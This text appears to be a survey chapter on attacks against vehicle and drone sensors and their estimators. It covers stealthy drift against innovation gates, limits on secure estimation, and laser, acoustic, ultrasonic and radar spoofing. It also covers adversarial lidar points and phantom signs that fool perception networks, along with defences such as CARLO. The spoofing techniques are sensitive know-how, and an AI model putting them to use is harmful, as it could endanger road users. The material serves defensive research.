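
0.2 × 1 − 0.2 × e

The change is zero at e = 1, so the error settles at 1 m. It reaches 0.89 m within the first second and never exceeds 1 m. The unspoofed sensor doesn't trip its own gate either, so the attack stays hidden but can have only a small effect.

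*Relaxing Integrity Requirements for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jovanov and Pajic, 2017) restates the general condition for a hidden error to grow without limit. The system must have a kind of error that does not die away by itself and that affects only the compromised sensors, and the attacker must be able to push the estimate in the direction of that error. In matrix terms, the model must have an eigenvalue of size 1 or more whose eigenvector affects only those sensors. If every error dies away by itself, a hidden attack can reach only a bounded set of states, as *Safety monitoring under stealthy sensor injection attacks using reachable sets* (2023) explains.

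The single-sensor example drifts without limit because a position error does not shrink on its own. A wheel-speed sensor can slow the drift but cannot stop it, because a car's wheels turn at the same speed whether the car is in the right place or 100 m away. Stopping the drift requires another sensor that responds to position. Self-driving cars often have one, since they can match camera images to a detailed map, as Zhang and colleagues describe in their survey, but a drone that gets its position only from GNSS has no such second sensor.

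### What counts as hidden

Only a very well-informed attacker can hold the innovation at exactly 1 m. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) explicitly assumes that the attacker in a "zero-alarm" attack knows the model, the filter and the detector, and sees the genuine readings in real time. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, in which computers control physical equipment.) Such an attacker can cancel the ordinary noise and place each reading just inside the limit.

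A lack of rejections can expose such an attack. A gate that normally rejects 5% of genuine readings has only about a 0.6% chance of accepting 100 in a row, so in the example, ten seconds without a rejection would be suspicious. *On Reachable Sets of Hidden CPS Sensor Attacks* (2017) therefore considers an attacker who keeps the alarm rate normal. This attacker can still cause arbitrarily large errors if the system is unstable without its controller.

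Averaging over time also helps the defender, because genuine innovations scatter around zero while the attacker's have a steady bias. If genuine innovations scatter by 1 m, the average of 100 scatters by only 0.1 m, and a constant bias of 1 m stands out. An attacker who knows about the averaging can reduce the bias to 0.1 m, but the estimate then drifts at only 0.2 m a second. Jovanov and Pajic prove their results for a broad class of detectors, including those that add up evidence over a window of time. These detectors slow the drift but don't limit its final size.

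Attackers may not need inside information to find the limit. Dash, Karimibiuki and Pattabiraman (2019) devised an automated way to derive a robotic vehicle's estimation model and, from it, the detector's threshold and time window. Small deviations below that threshold can have severe consequences if the attacker sustains them and chooses when and where they occur.

Jovanov and Pajic also found that a defender needs only a small share of readings to be trustworthy. They assumed an attacker who controls every sensor's messages and knows in advance which ones will carry an authentication code he cannot forge. Even then, either the estimation error stays bounded or the attack becomes detectable, provided authenticated readings come often enough and in long enough runs. In three automotive case studies, authenticating less than 10% of the messages was enough for satisfactory control.

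In the stationary example, one authenticated reading per second is enough to limit the error. That reading gives the true position, 0 m, and if the estimate is off by more than about 1 m, the gate rejects the reading and raises an alarm. An attacker who knows the timing can push the estimate past 1 m and bring it back before the next authenticated reading, but the error never exceeds 1.8 m.

Authentication of this kind protects the link between the sensor and the estimator. It does not protect against a counterfeit satellite signal, because the deceived receiver will attach a valid code to its false position. *Coding Schemes for Securing Cyber-Physical Systems Against Stealthy Data Injection Attacks*, by Miao, Zhu and colleagues, proposes transforming the sensors' outputs with a coding matrix so that injected data increase the residual. This defence has the same limit, and an attacker who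 learned the matrix could also design an injection that avoids the increase.

### How many false sensors an estimator can tolerate

Other theorists tried to obtain a correct estimate despite the attack. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, assume that s of the sensors are corrupted and can report any values. The estimator is not given the set of corrupted sensors, which stays the same over time. They also assume that the other sensors have no noise and that the model is exact.

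Under these assumptions, the estimator can recover the true state if and only if the state remains observable after any 2s sensors are removed. "Observable" means that the remaining readings over several time steps are consistent with only one state.

The factor of two arises because the attacker can create a tie. Suppose only 2s sensors can distinguish state P from state Q. The true state is P, and the attacker makes s of those sensors report Q. Now s sensors indicate P, s indicate Q, and the rest are consistent with both. Either state would require exactly s sensors to be false, so no algorithm can determine which is true.

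For identical sensors, this means that fewer than half may be corrupted. Suppose five sensors all measure position. If two are corrupted (s = 2), removing any four leaves one, which is enough to determine the position. If three report 0 m and two report 10 m, only 0 m is consistent with at most two false sensors. If three are corrupted (s = 3), the attacker can make all three report 10 m, and the same rule picks the false position and discards the two uncorrupted sensors. With four sensors, only one may be corrupted, because a two-two split doesn't show which pair is correct.

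A system whose sensors measure different quantities may tolerate far fewer false sensors than one with identical sensors. If two of five sensors measure position and the other three measure wheel speed, removing the two position sensors leaves the position unobservable, so the system cannot tolerate even one false position sensor. The two position readings will disagree, which shows that one is wrong, but the wheel-speed readings are not enough to determine which.

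Fawzi and colleagues also prove that almost all systems can tolerate attacks on the maximum number of sensors, just under half. "Almost all" here refers to matrices with arbitrary entries. A real vehicle's matrices contain many exact zeros (position does not affect wheel speed, for example), and these can make it one of the exceptions.

The calculation can also be slow, because finding the smallest set of false sensors that explains the data is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case efficiently. A vehicle with five sensors could check all 32 subsets. For large networks, Fawzi and colleagues offer a faster method that minimizes the total size of the discrepancies instead of the number of false sensors. It cannot correct more false sensors than the exhaustive search, and it sometimes corrects fewer.

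### Noise and model error

Real sensors have noise, so the estimator cannot recover the state exactly even without an attack. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) therefore defines an attack as effective if it makes the estimation error larger than that of a Kalman filter with the same sensors and no attack.

Suppose the five position sensors each have normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 m, and the agent uses the median of their readings. Two corrupted sensors cannot move the median far, but if both report values well above the truth, the median becomes the highest of the three uncorrupted readings. This turns random noise into a steady bias, with the estimate on average 0.85 m too high.

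An inexact model also lets the attacker hide a larger bias. The recovery method compares readings from different moments, so it uses the model to calculate how the state changed between them. If the model has the car's speed wrong by 0.5 m/s, uncorrupted position readings taken four seconds apart will appear inconsistent by 2 m. The estimator has to tolerate a mismatch of that size to avoid flagging uncorrupted sensors, so an attacker can hide a bias of similar size.

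Pajic, Weimer and colleagues (2014) derived a bound on the resulting estimation error in *Robustness of Attack-Resilient State Estimators*. They also treated timing faults, such as delays and poor synchronization between sensors, as a form of model error. They guarantee that an attacker cannot use these imperfections to destabilize the system. A bounded error can still be too large for the task. An error of one metre can put a car in the wrong lane, though it may not matter to a ship in open water.

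### Budgets for attacks on learned policies

Many agents now choose actions with a learned policy, a function trained to turn observations into actions. Researchers usually describe an attacker who targets such a policy by a budget, the largest change the attacker may make to each observation.

Huan Zhang, Hongge Chen and colleagues (2020) formalized this in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. In their state-adversarial Markov decision process, the attacker can show the agent a false state ŝ in place of the true state s at every step. The false state must come from an allowed set around s, for example all states in which no measured quantity differs from its true value by more than ε. The agent chooses its action based on ŝ, but the world responds according to s.

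When the agent's policy is fixed, finding the most damaging attacker is an ordinary decision problem in which the attacker's actions are the false observations and its reward is the agent's losses. A tester can therefore train an attacker with the same methods that trained the agent. The trained attacker may not be the most damaging one possible, so a policy that withstands it could still fail against a stronger one.

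Zhang, Chen and colleagues also showed that the agent's loss is limited if its choice of action changes little within the allowed set, and they trained agents with a penalty for such changes. In their experiments with the video game Pong, the attacker could change each pixel's brightness by one level out of 255. Under this attack, the ordinary policy went from winning every point to losing every point, while the policy trained with the penalty still won.

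This budget limits how far the false observation can be from the truth, while an innovation gate limits how far it can be from the agent's prediction, which the attacker may already have shifted. The difference is large in the example of the stationary agent.

| Limit on the attacker | Largest error in the first minute |
|---|---|
| Reading within 1 m of the prediction | 120 m |
| The same, with an honest second position sensor | 1 m |
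| The same, with one sensor and one authenticated reading a second | 1.8 m |
| One sensor, reading within 1 m of the truth | 1 m |

A policy robust to a budget of 1 m may therefore have no protection against a slow drift. By the end of the minute, the false reading is about 120 m from the truth, far beyond that budget.

In *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022) extend earlier work on stealthy attacks to systems that use learned perception. Their controller uses both camera images and readings from physical sensors, and the attacker can falsify both. They define an attack as stealthy if the attacked data is so nearly indistinguishable from normal data that every possible detector does little better than guessing.

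An attacker can provably push some systems into an unsafe state by feeding the controller the readings and images that would come from a vehicle behaving normally, while the real vehicle deviates. A system is more vulnerable if it diverges quickly without control and its controller normally corrects disturbances quickly. The second condition is unwelcome because fast correction is usually a sign of good control. The attacker also needs a good estimate of the true state and the ability to supply matching camera images in real time, which is much more than most spoofers can do from outside a vehicle.

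### Who sets the number

None of these theorems determines how many sensors an attacker will control. Fawzi and colleagues' only assumption about the attacker is this number, s, which the designer has to supply. *Attack models and scenarios for networked control systems* describes attackers more fully, by their knowledge of the system, the data they can read and the data they can alter. It illustrates the scheme with attacks on four connected water tanks under wireless control. Anyone using the scheme still has to decide which of these resources a realistic attacker has.

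Counting corrupted devices makes more sense for the power grid, where each extra meter can mean another break-in, than for spoofing, where a single transmitter can deceive every GNSS receiver within range. Suppose a vehicle estimates its position from three GNSS receivers, a camera matched to a map, and a lidar matched to a map. One spoofer controls three of the five sources, and the estimator will discard the camera and lidar in favour of the false position. A designer who assumes that one attack corrupts one sensor will wrongly conclude that the vehicle tolerates two attacks.

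The designer could instead give the three receivers one vote between them. The vehicle then has three sources (the receivers, the camera and the lidar) and tolerates the loss of any one, provided the camera and lidar fail separately. They might not if both rely on the same faulty map or the attacker stages a scene that misleads both.

Independence matters just as much for the probability of failure. If each of five sensors fails independently on one trip in 1,000, three or more will fail together on about one trip in 100 million. If a common cause affects three of them on one trip in 100,000, the true risk is roughly 1,000 times higher. An attacker deliberately looks for common causes, so records of accidental faults are a poor guide to how often he will find one.

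Sensors of the same model are likely to share physical weaknesses. In *Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trace many attacks to physical properties of a sensor's components, such as the frequency at which the moving part of a motion sensor resonates. Most of the studies they reviewed also assume that the attacker can examine an identical device beforehand, so what the attacker learns from one copy may work against all of them. They conclude that sensor fusion and feedback control each help against some attacks, but neither is a complete defence.

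The budget ε raises the same problem. Researchers often choose it for mathematical convenience, and a limit of one brightness level per pixel poorly describes a sticker or a laser, which changes a few pixels a great deal. Satellite positioning at least has a published reference point in TEXBAT, where the position pushes move a receiver by 600 m. A designer who sets a budget of 1 m therefore needs another reason to believe an attacker will stay within it.

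## Light, sound and radio against vehicle sensors, 2015 to 2019

Designers need evidence from real hardware to decide how many sensors an attacker might corrupt, and by how much. Until about 2015, most of that evidence concerned satellite receivers. *Practical cyber-attacks on autonomous vehicles* (Stottelaar, 2015), a University of Twente thesis, called the literature on attacks against self-driving cars limited and theoretical. Over the next four years, experimenters showed that cameras, lidars, radars, ultrasonic sensors and motion sensors also accept false signals, although the false readings they could produce varied widely between sensors.

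### Signals a sensor should and should not respond to

Xiao and colleagues call a signal "in-band" if it is the kind the sensor is built to measure, such as a false lidar pulse. Any other signal that changes the reading is "out-of-band", and is either out-of-range or cross-field. An out-of-range signal is of the right physical kind but too strong or at the wrong frequency, like a laser that saturates a camera. A cross-field signal is of a different physical kind, like a sound that shakes a motion sensor.

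The distinction matters mostly for defence, because a designer can in principle filter out or shield against an out-of-band signal without losing anything the sensor needs. A filter that stopped false lidar pulses would also stop the real reflections, so a defence against in-band signals has to use something else, such as signal timing or a second sensor.

Manufacturers often don't know which out-of-band signals to block. According to Xiao and colleagues, sensor tests mainly measure accuracy with in-band signals, and data sheets leave out most unintended responses. Electromagnetic compatibility tests expose sensors to unwanted radio signals, but only in certain frequency ranges.

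### Cameras: dazzle and projected light

A camera adjusts its exposure and amplification to keep the image at a usable brightness. If a light is too strong for the camera to compensate, the affected pixels reach their maximum value and the image no longer shows what is behind the glare. This is jamming rather than spoofing, but software that looks only for vehicles may still treat the result as an empty road.

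In *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors*, Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues (2015) shone several light sources at a Mobileye C2-270, a windscreen camera that warns drivers of collisions and lane departures. They measured how much the distribution of brightness in the image changed. A laser pointer hid part of the scene. Infrared lamps, which a driver would not see, worked in a dark room but changed the image little in a lit one.

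They then switched the lights on suddenly, to exploit the time the camera's automatic controls need to adapt. One infrared source blanked the image for 5.3 seconds, which included about five seconds while it was on and 0.3 seconds while the camera recovered. The camera did not adapt to the laser at all.

To find out whether the warnings failed too, the team played dashboard footage on a tablet in front of the camera and fed the device a simulated speed of 130 km/h. The device detected the car ahead with the laser off and displayed nothing with the laser on. A real car at that speed covers about 180 m in five seconds. Keeping the laser on the lens for that long would be difficult, because the beam was 1.5 mm wide at half a metre and the lens about 5 mm.

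The narrow beam is also why Petit and colleagues recommend several cameras with overlapping views, although a wider beam could hit more than one. A filter can block infrared light by day, but a camera that relies on infrared at night has to remove the filter then. If the camera switches the filter automatically, an attacker might use bursts of light to make it switch repeatedly. Lenses that darken under intense light avoid this problem and leave ordinary low-light images unaffected. Petit and colleagues propose these measures but did not test them.

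Dazzling a camera removes objects from its image, but adding a convincing fake object is harder. In *Can You Trust Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Yan, Xu and Liu considered this extremely difficult to do by sending signals into the camera. An attacker can instead project a picture into the scene. *MobilBye* (2019) did this with a projector carried by a drone, and a Mobileye device in a moving car treated the projected traffic sign as real. The camera had recorded the scene correctly, so neither a filter nor better exposure control would have helped. Later attacks optimized such images against the neural networks that interpret them.

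### Lidar: false return pulses

A lidar calculates the distance to an object as

d = c·t / 2

where c is the speed of light and t is the time between sending and receiving. The division by two accounts for the trip out and back. A lidar with a range of 200 m has to listen for about 1.33 microseconds after each pulse. If a false pulse arrives within that window, the lidar records a point at the corresponding distance, and every 6.7 nanoseconds of delay moves the point a metre further away.

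Petit and colleagues attacked an Ibeo LUX 3, a lidar for cars, while it faced a wall one metre away. They first picked up its pulses and sent them back from another position, and echoes appeared at 20 and 50 m. The lidar evidently could not tell its own reflections from pulses sent from elsewhere. The team then generated copies of the pulses with an adjustable delay, which let them place a false wall at about 50 m, or several at once at 40, 50 and 70 m. The equipment they described as necessary for an attack cost less than $60.

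The lidar's own software labelled the false walls "unknown big" objects and occasionally cars. An innovation gate gives little protection against an object that has only just appeared, because there is no prediction to compare it with. But the software tracked the false walls poorly, taking the same one for three different objects in less than half a second. The attackers could reverse an object's apparent direction from one frame to the next, but they had not shown that they could give it a steady, believable path. They also suggested filling all 65 places in the tracker with false objects so that it would lose real ones.

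The nearest false object appeared at 20 m. Petit and colleagues attribute this to a delay of 64 nanoseconds in their electronics, but by the formula above that accounts for only about 10 m, so something else must have contributed. They did not test the range of the attack, but TechSpot reported that it could fool cars from up to 330 feet (100 m). The paper gives that figure only for the reach of the laser. At that distance, picking up the lidar's pulses is much harder than sending light back, because neighbouring pulses are about 1.5 m apart and the detector was 5 mm wide.

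In work from 2017, a group at KAIST in South Korea attacked the Velodyne VLP-16, a rotating lidar. The group made false points appear closer to the lidar than the spoofing device was, which Petit's team had not managed. Kim presents the work to students in *Attacking Self-driving Cars*.

If the attacker stands 30 m away, a lidar pulse reaches him after 0.1 microseconds and an immediate reply takes as long to return, so the false point appears at 30 m. Delaying the reply within the same cycle can only move the point further away. If the lidar fires at a fixed rhythm, he can bring the point nearer by waiting almost a full cycle, so that his pulse arrives 0.1 microseconds after the next firing. The lidar then records a point at 15 m, in the direction of that next pulse. The KAIST group also blinded the lidar in a chosen direction by saturating its detector with strong light.

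Random timing counters an attacker who anticipates the next pulse. If each firing varied unpredictably by up to a microsecond, his false points would scatter over 150 m. He could still answer pulses he had already received, and so place objects at his own distance or beyond. Random timing is also awkward for a rotating lidar, which needs the exact angle of each firing. Petit and colleagues therefore suggest skipping some pulses at random but still checking for echoes, since an echo without a pulse shows that something is wrong.

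Petit and colleagues also propose two defenses that reduce the lidar's performance. Measuring each point four times exposes an attacker who is out of step with the lidar, but it cuts the scan rate from 50 a second to 12.5. Halving the listening window gives the attacker less time but halves the range to 100 m. A second lidar on another wavelength would force the attacker to spoof both, and Petit and colleagues expect the hardware for that to exceed the budget they assume for him.

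Manufacturers have since adopted random timing in many lidar models. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024) compares nine lidars. None of the three from 2016 and 2017 has random timing, but five of the six from 2019 onwards have it.

### Ultrasonic sensors and radar: false echoes

The ultrasonic sensors in a car's bumpers calculate distance with the same formula as lidar, using the speed of sound (about 340 m/s) instead of the speed of light. One metre of distance corresponds to an echo delay of 5.9 milliseconds, nearly a million times longer than for lidar, so an attacker needs far less precise electronics.

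Yan and colleagues explain that the sensor calculates the distance to the nearest obstacle from the first echo. A false echo that arrives before the real one therefore makes an obstacle appear too close, while a later one has no effect. This means an attacker can use false echoes to add an obstacle but not remove one. To hide a real obstacle, the attacker has to drown out its echo or cancel it with an opposite sound wave. Yan and colleagues thought cancellation was possible in theory, given sophisticated hardware and algorithms.

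The researchers tested their attacks in the laboratory and outdoors on four cars, one of them a Tesla Model S. False echoes made cars display obstacles that did not exist. Jamming had worse consequences, because the Tesla ignored obstacles and hit them while parking itself or moving under its "Summon" feature with the driver outside. The car did not respond safely to jamming, even though jamming may be easy to notice in principle. A threat model that leaves out jamming because it gives the attacker little control would have excluded the study's most dangerous result.

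Radar uses radio waves and works over much longer distances, up to about 250 m in the systems that keep a car a set distance behind the one ahead. Many automotive radars send a continuous wave whose frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo returns, the transmitted frequency is higher than the echo's, and the radar calculates the distance from the difference. Motion also shifts the echo's frequency, and the radar uses this shift to calculate the object's speed.

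A convincing false echo must follow the radar's own sweep and indicate a speed that matches the change in distance. Yan and colleagues found that car radars can be jammed and spoofed, and they call their work the first experimental study of the question. They warn that the same attack may affect two car models differently, because the effect depends on how the rest of the car's system handles an odd reading.

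Unpredictable timing can help against false echoes here too, and so can comparing readings from neighbouring sensors. Cars already combine the distances from their bumper sensors to locate an object, and a false echo from a single loudspeaker may produce distances that fit no single obstacle. Loud noise would reach all the sensors at once, so to handle jamming, the car needs a rule for stopping when its sensors return no usable readings.

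### Gyroscopes and accelerometers: acoustic resonance

Small drones and phones measure rotation with a gyroscope that contains a tiny vibrating mass. When the device turns, the mass swings slightly sideways, and the chip measures this movement. Even a modest sound at one of the structure's resonant frequencies makes it vibrate strongly, and the chip registers the vibration as rotation. Engineers already knew that loud noise made gyroscopes less accurate. In *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors*, Son, Shin and colleagues (2015) asked whether an attacker could use noise to bring down a drone.

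The researchers played single audible and ultrasonic tones at 15 models of gyroscope from four manufacturers. Seven responded, and in the worst case the readings fluctuated 31 times as much as normal. The other eight are not necessarily immune, because the manufacturers' data sheets for five of them list a resonant frequency that the tests failed to reproduce.

The team then built two drones with vulnerable gyroscopes and fixed a small speaker 10 cm above the sensor. One drone lost control and crashed in all 20 trials. Its flight software used the gyroscope's readings without checking or filtering them, and its commands to the rotors swung between minimum and maximum. The second drone kept flying normally. Sound affected only the heading axis of its gyroscope, and its compass also measured heading. Both gyroscopes had failed the laboratory test, so testing the component alone would have wrongly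 suggested that the attack would disrupt the second drone's flight.

Assuming that an attacker can attach a speaker to the drone is generous to the attacker. Son and colleagues calculated that the same speaker could have crashed the drone from about 17 cm away, and a very powerful commercial loudspeaker from about 38 m. Their formula accounts only for how sound weakens with distance, not for the difficulty of aiming at a drone in flight. The longest range that Xiao and colleagues found in published experiments of this kind was 7.7 m.

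These attacks made the gyroscope's output useless without choosing its value. Trippel, Weisse and colleagues (2017), in *WALNUT*, achieved more control over accelerometers, which measure changes in speed and the direction of gravity. Their method exploits the fact that a digital sensor samples its signal at fixed intervals. If a vibration completes exactly five cycles between samples, every sample catches it at the same point, and the sensor reports a constant acceleration. If it completes slightly more than five, the reported value changes slowly. The general rule, known as aliasing, is

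apparent frequency = |f − k·fₛ|

where f is the frequency of the vibration, fₛ is the sampling rate and k is the whole number that makes the result smallest. A good filter would remove the vibration before sampling, but real filters let some of it through. An overloaded amplifier can also clip the signal unevenly, which leaves a steady bias.

Slow errors matter more to an agent than fast ones. Xiao and colleagues note that flight controllers are largely immune to disturbances faster than about five cycles a second. The noise in the gyroscope study was large enough to disrupt the controller anyway, but a slow false signal can be much smaller. It may also evade the innovation gate, because many estimators use motion sensors to make the prediction that the gate compares other measurements with.

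Trippel and colleagues tested 20 accelerometer models from five manufacturers. They could bias the output of 15 and impose a chosen signal on 13. They also made a fitness tracker count steps nobody had taken. In another test, they steered a toy car by playing sounds through the phone that controlled it. The app used the phone's accelerometer to steer the car, so the phone's own speaker was enough for the attack.

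Shielding is the simplest defence. Son and colleagues cite a figure of 120 decibels for the protection an inch of foam gives, which would reduce the sound's amplitude a millionfold. But in their own tests with paper, acrylic, aluminium and foam, between 16% and 60% of the effect remained, depending on the axis, and the choice of material made little difference. Enclosing the sensor can also overheat the circuit board. Designers could instead move the sensor's resonance to another frequency, but an attacker would then only have to find the new one.

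Trippel and colleagues proposed sampling at random moments, or taking pairs of samples half a vibration cycle apart so that the false signal cancels out. Both methods work best against a constant bias, and the team presented them as software changes. In *Un-Rocking Drones*, Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2023) class changes to the sampling rate as hardware modifications, along with shielding and new circuits, so an owner cannot easily apply them to existing drones. Both descriptions can be correct if some sensors let outside software set the sampling times and others fix them inside the chip. Rather than modify the hardware, Jeong and colleagues aim to recover the true readings from the corrupted ones.

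A backup gyroscope has to be a different model from the first, since identical ones resonate at the same frequency. Adding it means redesigning the circuit board and the control software. Xiao and colleagues suggest putting several sensing elements with different resonant frequencies into one chip, so that at least one keeps working during an attack.

### The attacker these experiments assumed

The attackers in these studies stay outside the computers and need only modest equipment. Most of them are also very close to their target.

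| Experiment | Target | Position of the attacker's device |
|---|---|---|
| Petit and colleagues, camera | Fixed, indoors | 0.5 to 2 m away |
| Petit and colleagues, lidar | Fixed, indoors | In the laboratory, range not tested |
| Son and colleagues, gyroscope | Drone in the air | Attached to the drone |
| Yan and colleagues, ultrasonic | Production cars, including one parking itself | Outside the car, without contact |
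| *MobilBye*, camera | Moving car | On a drone |

The threat model a paper states can be much broader than the one it tests. Petit and colleagues describe an attacker who drives beside the victim at high speed or hides equipment at the roadside. They expected their indoor results to carry over, but acknowledged the difficulty of aiming at a moving camera and synchronizing with a passing lidar quickly enough. Xiao and colleagues found laser attacks on optical sensors that worked from more than 10 m, but keeping the beam on the sensor at such distances often required a fixed installation. These experiments are good evidence that the sensors accept false signals, but much weaker evidence about how often someone could deliver those signals on a road.

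The studies also assumed different amounts of attacker knowledge. Petit's team treated both devices as black boxes. Yan and colleagues assumed the attacker could buy the same sensor and study it in advance, which is realistic for a mass-produced part. An attacker using sound must know the resonant frequency, so Xiao and colleagues class such attacks as white-box. The attacker can find that frequency without the manufacturer's help, though, by trying tones on an identical chip, as Son's team did.

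Nearly all the experiments attacked one type of sensor at a time, and few involved a complete agent. Yan's tests on the Tesla involved one, but at parking speed and at short distances where the attacked sensors had little backup. Petit and colleagues left simultaneous attacks on several sensors for later work, and they tested their lidar without a camera that could be used to check whether the false wall was real.

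## Attacks on learned perception and sensor fusion since 2019

A false lidar point affects a self-driving car only if the perception software makes it part of an object. In most self-driving cars, that software is now a neural network trained on labelled examples to detect cars, pedestrians and other obstacles. From 2019, researchers designed false data to fool the network as well as the sensor. They found that a few dozen false lidar points, a picture on a screen or an oddly shaped object could make the software detect a nonexistent vehicle or sign, or miss a real one.

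### How sixty points became a car

Cao, Zhou and colleagues studied Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019). They reproduced the KAIST group's laser attack on the Velodyne VLP-16 and raised the number of false points from about 10 to about 100, 60 of them reliably. They then added false points to lidar data recorded on the road. Apollo reported no false obstacle, whether the team replayed the points unchanged, placed them at 100 angles around the car or tried 100 random patterns of 160 points.

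The team got further with a white-box attack. Apollo divides the area around the car into a grid of 512 by 512 cells and describes the points in each cell by eight numbers, such as their greatest height. From these the network calculates several scores per cell. One, "objectness", is the probability that the cell belongs to an obstacle, and another, "positiveness", is the confidence in the detection. Further software joins neighbouring cells with high scores into a single object. The attack shifts, rotates and stretches the pattern of false points to make this sum as small as possible:

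Σ w · (1 − objectness × positiveness)

The sum runs over all the cells, and the weight w is largest where the attacker wants the obstacle to appear. The sum is small when both scores are high there.

Standard optimization often got stuck on poor patterns, so the team started it from many positions. Averaged over attacks with 20, 40 and 60 points, this raised the success rate from 18.9% to 43.3%. With 60 points, about 75% of attempts produced a fake obstacle between 2 and 8 m ahead of the car. All the successful fakes were detected as vehicles, although the team had not aimed for that.

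Flattening the three-dimensional point cloud into a grid helped the attack because it loses information about height, so reflections from the road can merge with the false points. In one case, 20 false points produced an obstacle of 283 points. Cao and colleagues (2019) suggest removing ground reflections before the network processes the data.

In Apollo's simulator, a false obstacle made a moving car brake from 43 km/h to a standstill within a second, and another kept a car waiting after its traffic light had turned green. The simulator does not model vehicle physics and moves the car exactly as the software plans. Stopping that fast requires decelerating at about 12 m/s², which is more than an ordinary car can achieve. The experiment is good evidence that Apollo would command hard braking, but a real car would take longer to stop. The team also added all the false points digitally and did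 not aim a laser at a moving car.

### Why so few points are enough

A real car 5 to 8 m ahead returns about 2,000 points and fills about 15° of the lidar's horizontal view. In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) asked why 60 spoofed points over 8° could pass for a car. They noticed that a network also has to recognize cars that return very few points because they are far away or partly hidden by another vehicle.

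To test this explanation, they took the points of 100 partly hidden cars and moved them to just in front of the vehicle, with nothing in between. Three networks still detected every car, and in 99.5% of cases the confidence score changed by less than 10%. Moving the points of 100 distant cars closer gave similar results. The networks had learned to recognize a partial car without checking whether anything was hiding the rest of it.

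An attacker who knows nothing about a detector's network can still fool it with the points of a partly hidden car, copied from a public dataset or calculated from a three-dimensional model. Sun and colleagues assumed that the attacker could add at most 200 points within a 10° angle, which was the limit of their own laser equipment. They tested the attack on about 15,000 recorded scenes with Apollo 5.0 and two other widely used detectors, PointPillars and PointRCNN. With more than 60 points, it succeeded over 80% of the time on all three. By contrast, 20 patterns from the white-box method that fooled Apollo all failed against the other two.

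These tests were again mainly digital, with some preliminary laser trials in the laboratory. Unplanned laser patterns had produced no obstacle in the 2019 study, but Sun's team found that such patterns worked against Apollo 5.0. The new software may not be the only reason, since the later laser produced more points. Even so, the 2019 result would have been a poor guide to the system a year later. The two detectors that the team trained also became easier to fool as training improved their normal performance.

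### Checking whether an object blocks the light

A solid car stops laser pulses, so few points should lie behind it. Sun's team used this fact in a detector called CARLO, which examines each object that the network reports. One of its measures is

g = points behind the object / all points in that part of the view

If that part of the view normally returns 2,000 points and an attacker replaces 60 of them, as many as 1,940 could still come from behind the supposed car, which would make g 0.97. For a real car, g is small. The measure takes about 5 milliseconds per object, but reflections from the ground make it unreliable in borderline cases. In those cases, CARLO calculates how much of the object's volume is empty space, which takes about 100 milliseconds. Most objects need only the quick check, so the average is 8.5 milliseconds.

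CARLO reduced the attack's mean success rate from around 80% to 5.5%. At most 0.5% of the objects it rejected were real vehicles, all at least 40 m away. Sun and colleagues also redesigned the network so that it first scores every point in the view from the lidar's position, where the gaps between false points are easy to see. This reduced the success rate to 2.3%, with a small loss of accuracy on ordinary cars. Training the existing networks on examples of the attack was much less effective. The success rate against PointPillars fell only from 83.6% to 70.1%, and detection of the hardest real cars became more than 10% worse.

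The team then tried to defeat both defences with attacks designed around them, and failed. Against CARLO, they tried to shrink the box that the network draws around the false car, because a smaller box contains less empty space. But their attack could only move and rotate the false points as a group, which hardly changes the size of the box. A more flexible attack might do better. The defence also depends on the limit of 200 points, since a laser that could supply 2,000 could imitate a solid surface. That limit reflects one laboratory's equipment in 2020, so testers need to update it as lasers improve.

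Some false objects also pass the check because of where they are. A real lorry blocks the lidar's view of the space behind it, so the lidar would return few points from there whether or not a car was present. A false car placed there therefore breaks no rule about empty space.

### Phantom signs and missing obstacles

Cameras have a similar weakness. *Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks on two commercial driver-assistance systems, the Mobileye 630 and the Tesla Model X, the latter with two generations of its computer. Both systems treated a flat image as a real object. In one attack, the researchers inserted a stop sign into an advertisement on a digital billboard. They report that a Tesla on autopilot stopped in the middle of the road in response to the sign, which appeared for 125 milliseconds.

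This attack requires only control of a screen that the car's camera will pass, with no access to the car's software and no equipment near the car. The billboard test shows that the attack can work, but it doesn't measure how often phantoms succeed in traffic. It is still stronger evidence of a system-level effect than a success rate on recorded data, because a production car acted on the false sign.

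The proposed defence checks whether a detected object is physically plausible. In the January 2020 version of the paper, a model examines the object's surroundings, surface and reflected light. A stop sign in the middle of an advertisement fits its surroundings badly, and a projected figure may show the texture of the wall behind it. RSA Conference's *Securing Tesla and Mobileye from Split-Second Phantom Attacks* describes a countermeasure built from four neural networks.

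The January version reports an AUC of 0.99 for the model. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen phantom as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real object. It does not measure how many real objects the car will reject at the threshold a manufacturer chooses, and rejecting a real stop sign can be more dangerous than obeying a false one. If the threshold rejects 1% of real signs, a car that passes 200 signs in a day will ignore two of them on average, probably on a day with no attack.

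Hiding a real obstacle is usually more dangerous than faking one, because the car may not brake for an obstacle it doesn't detect. Earlier attempts to hide objects mainly degraded the perception network's performance. *You Can't See Me* (2022) uses laser spoofing to remove a real obstacle's lidar points before the network processes them. This is possible in principle because many lidars keep only one return per pulse, so a false return can replace the genuine one. Software often then discards the false return if it seems to come from too close to the sensor.

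*SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) lists this removal attack as white-box. But an attacker who deletes lidar points should need to know more about the lidar and its filters than about the network, since no network can find an obstacle in data that no longer contains it. CARLO would not help, because it examines only objects that the network has reported. A region without returns could indicate an attack, but open sky and dark or wet surfaces also return little light.

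### Consistency over time

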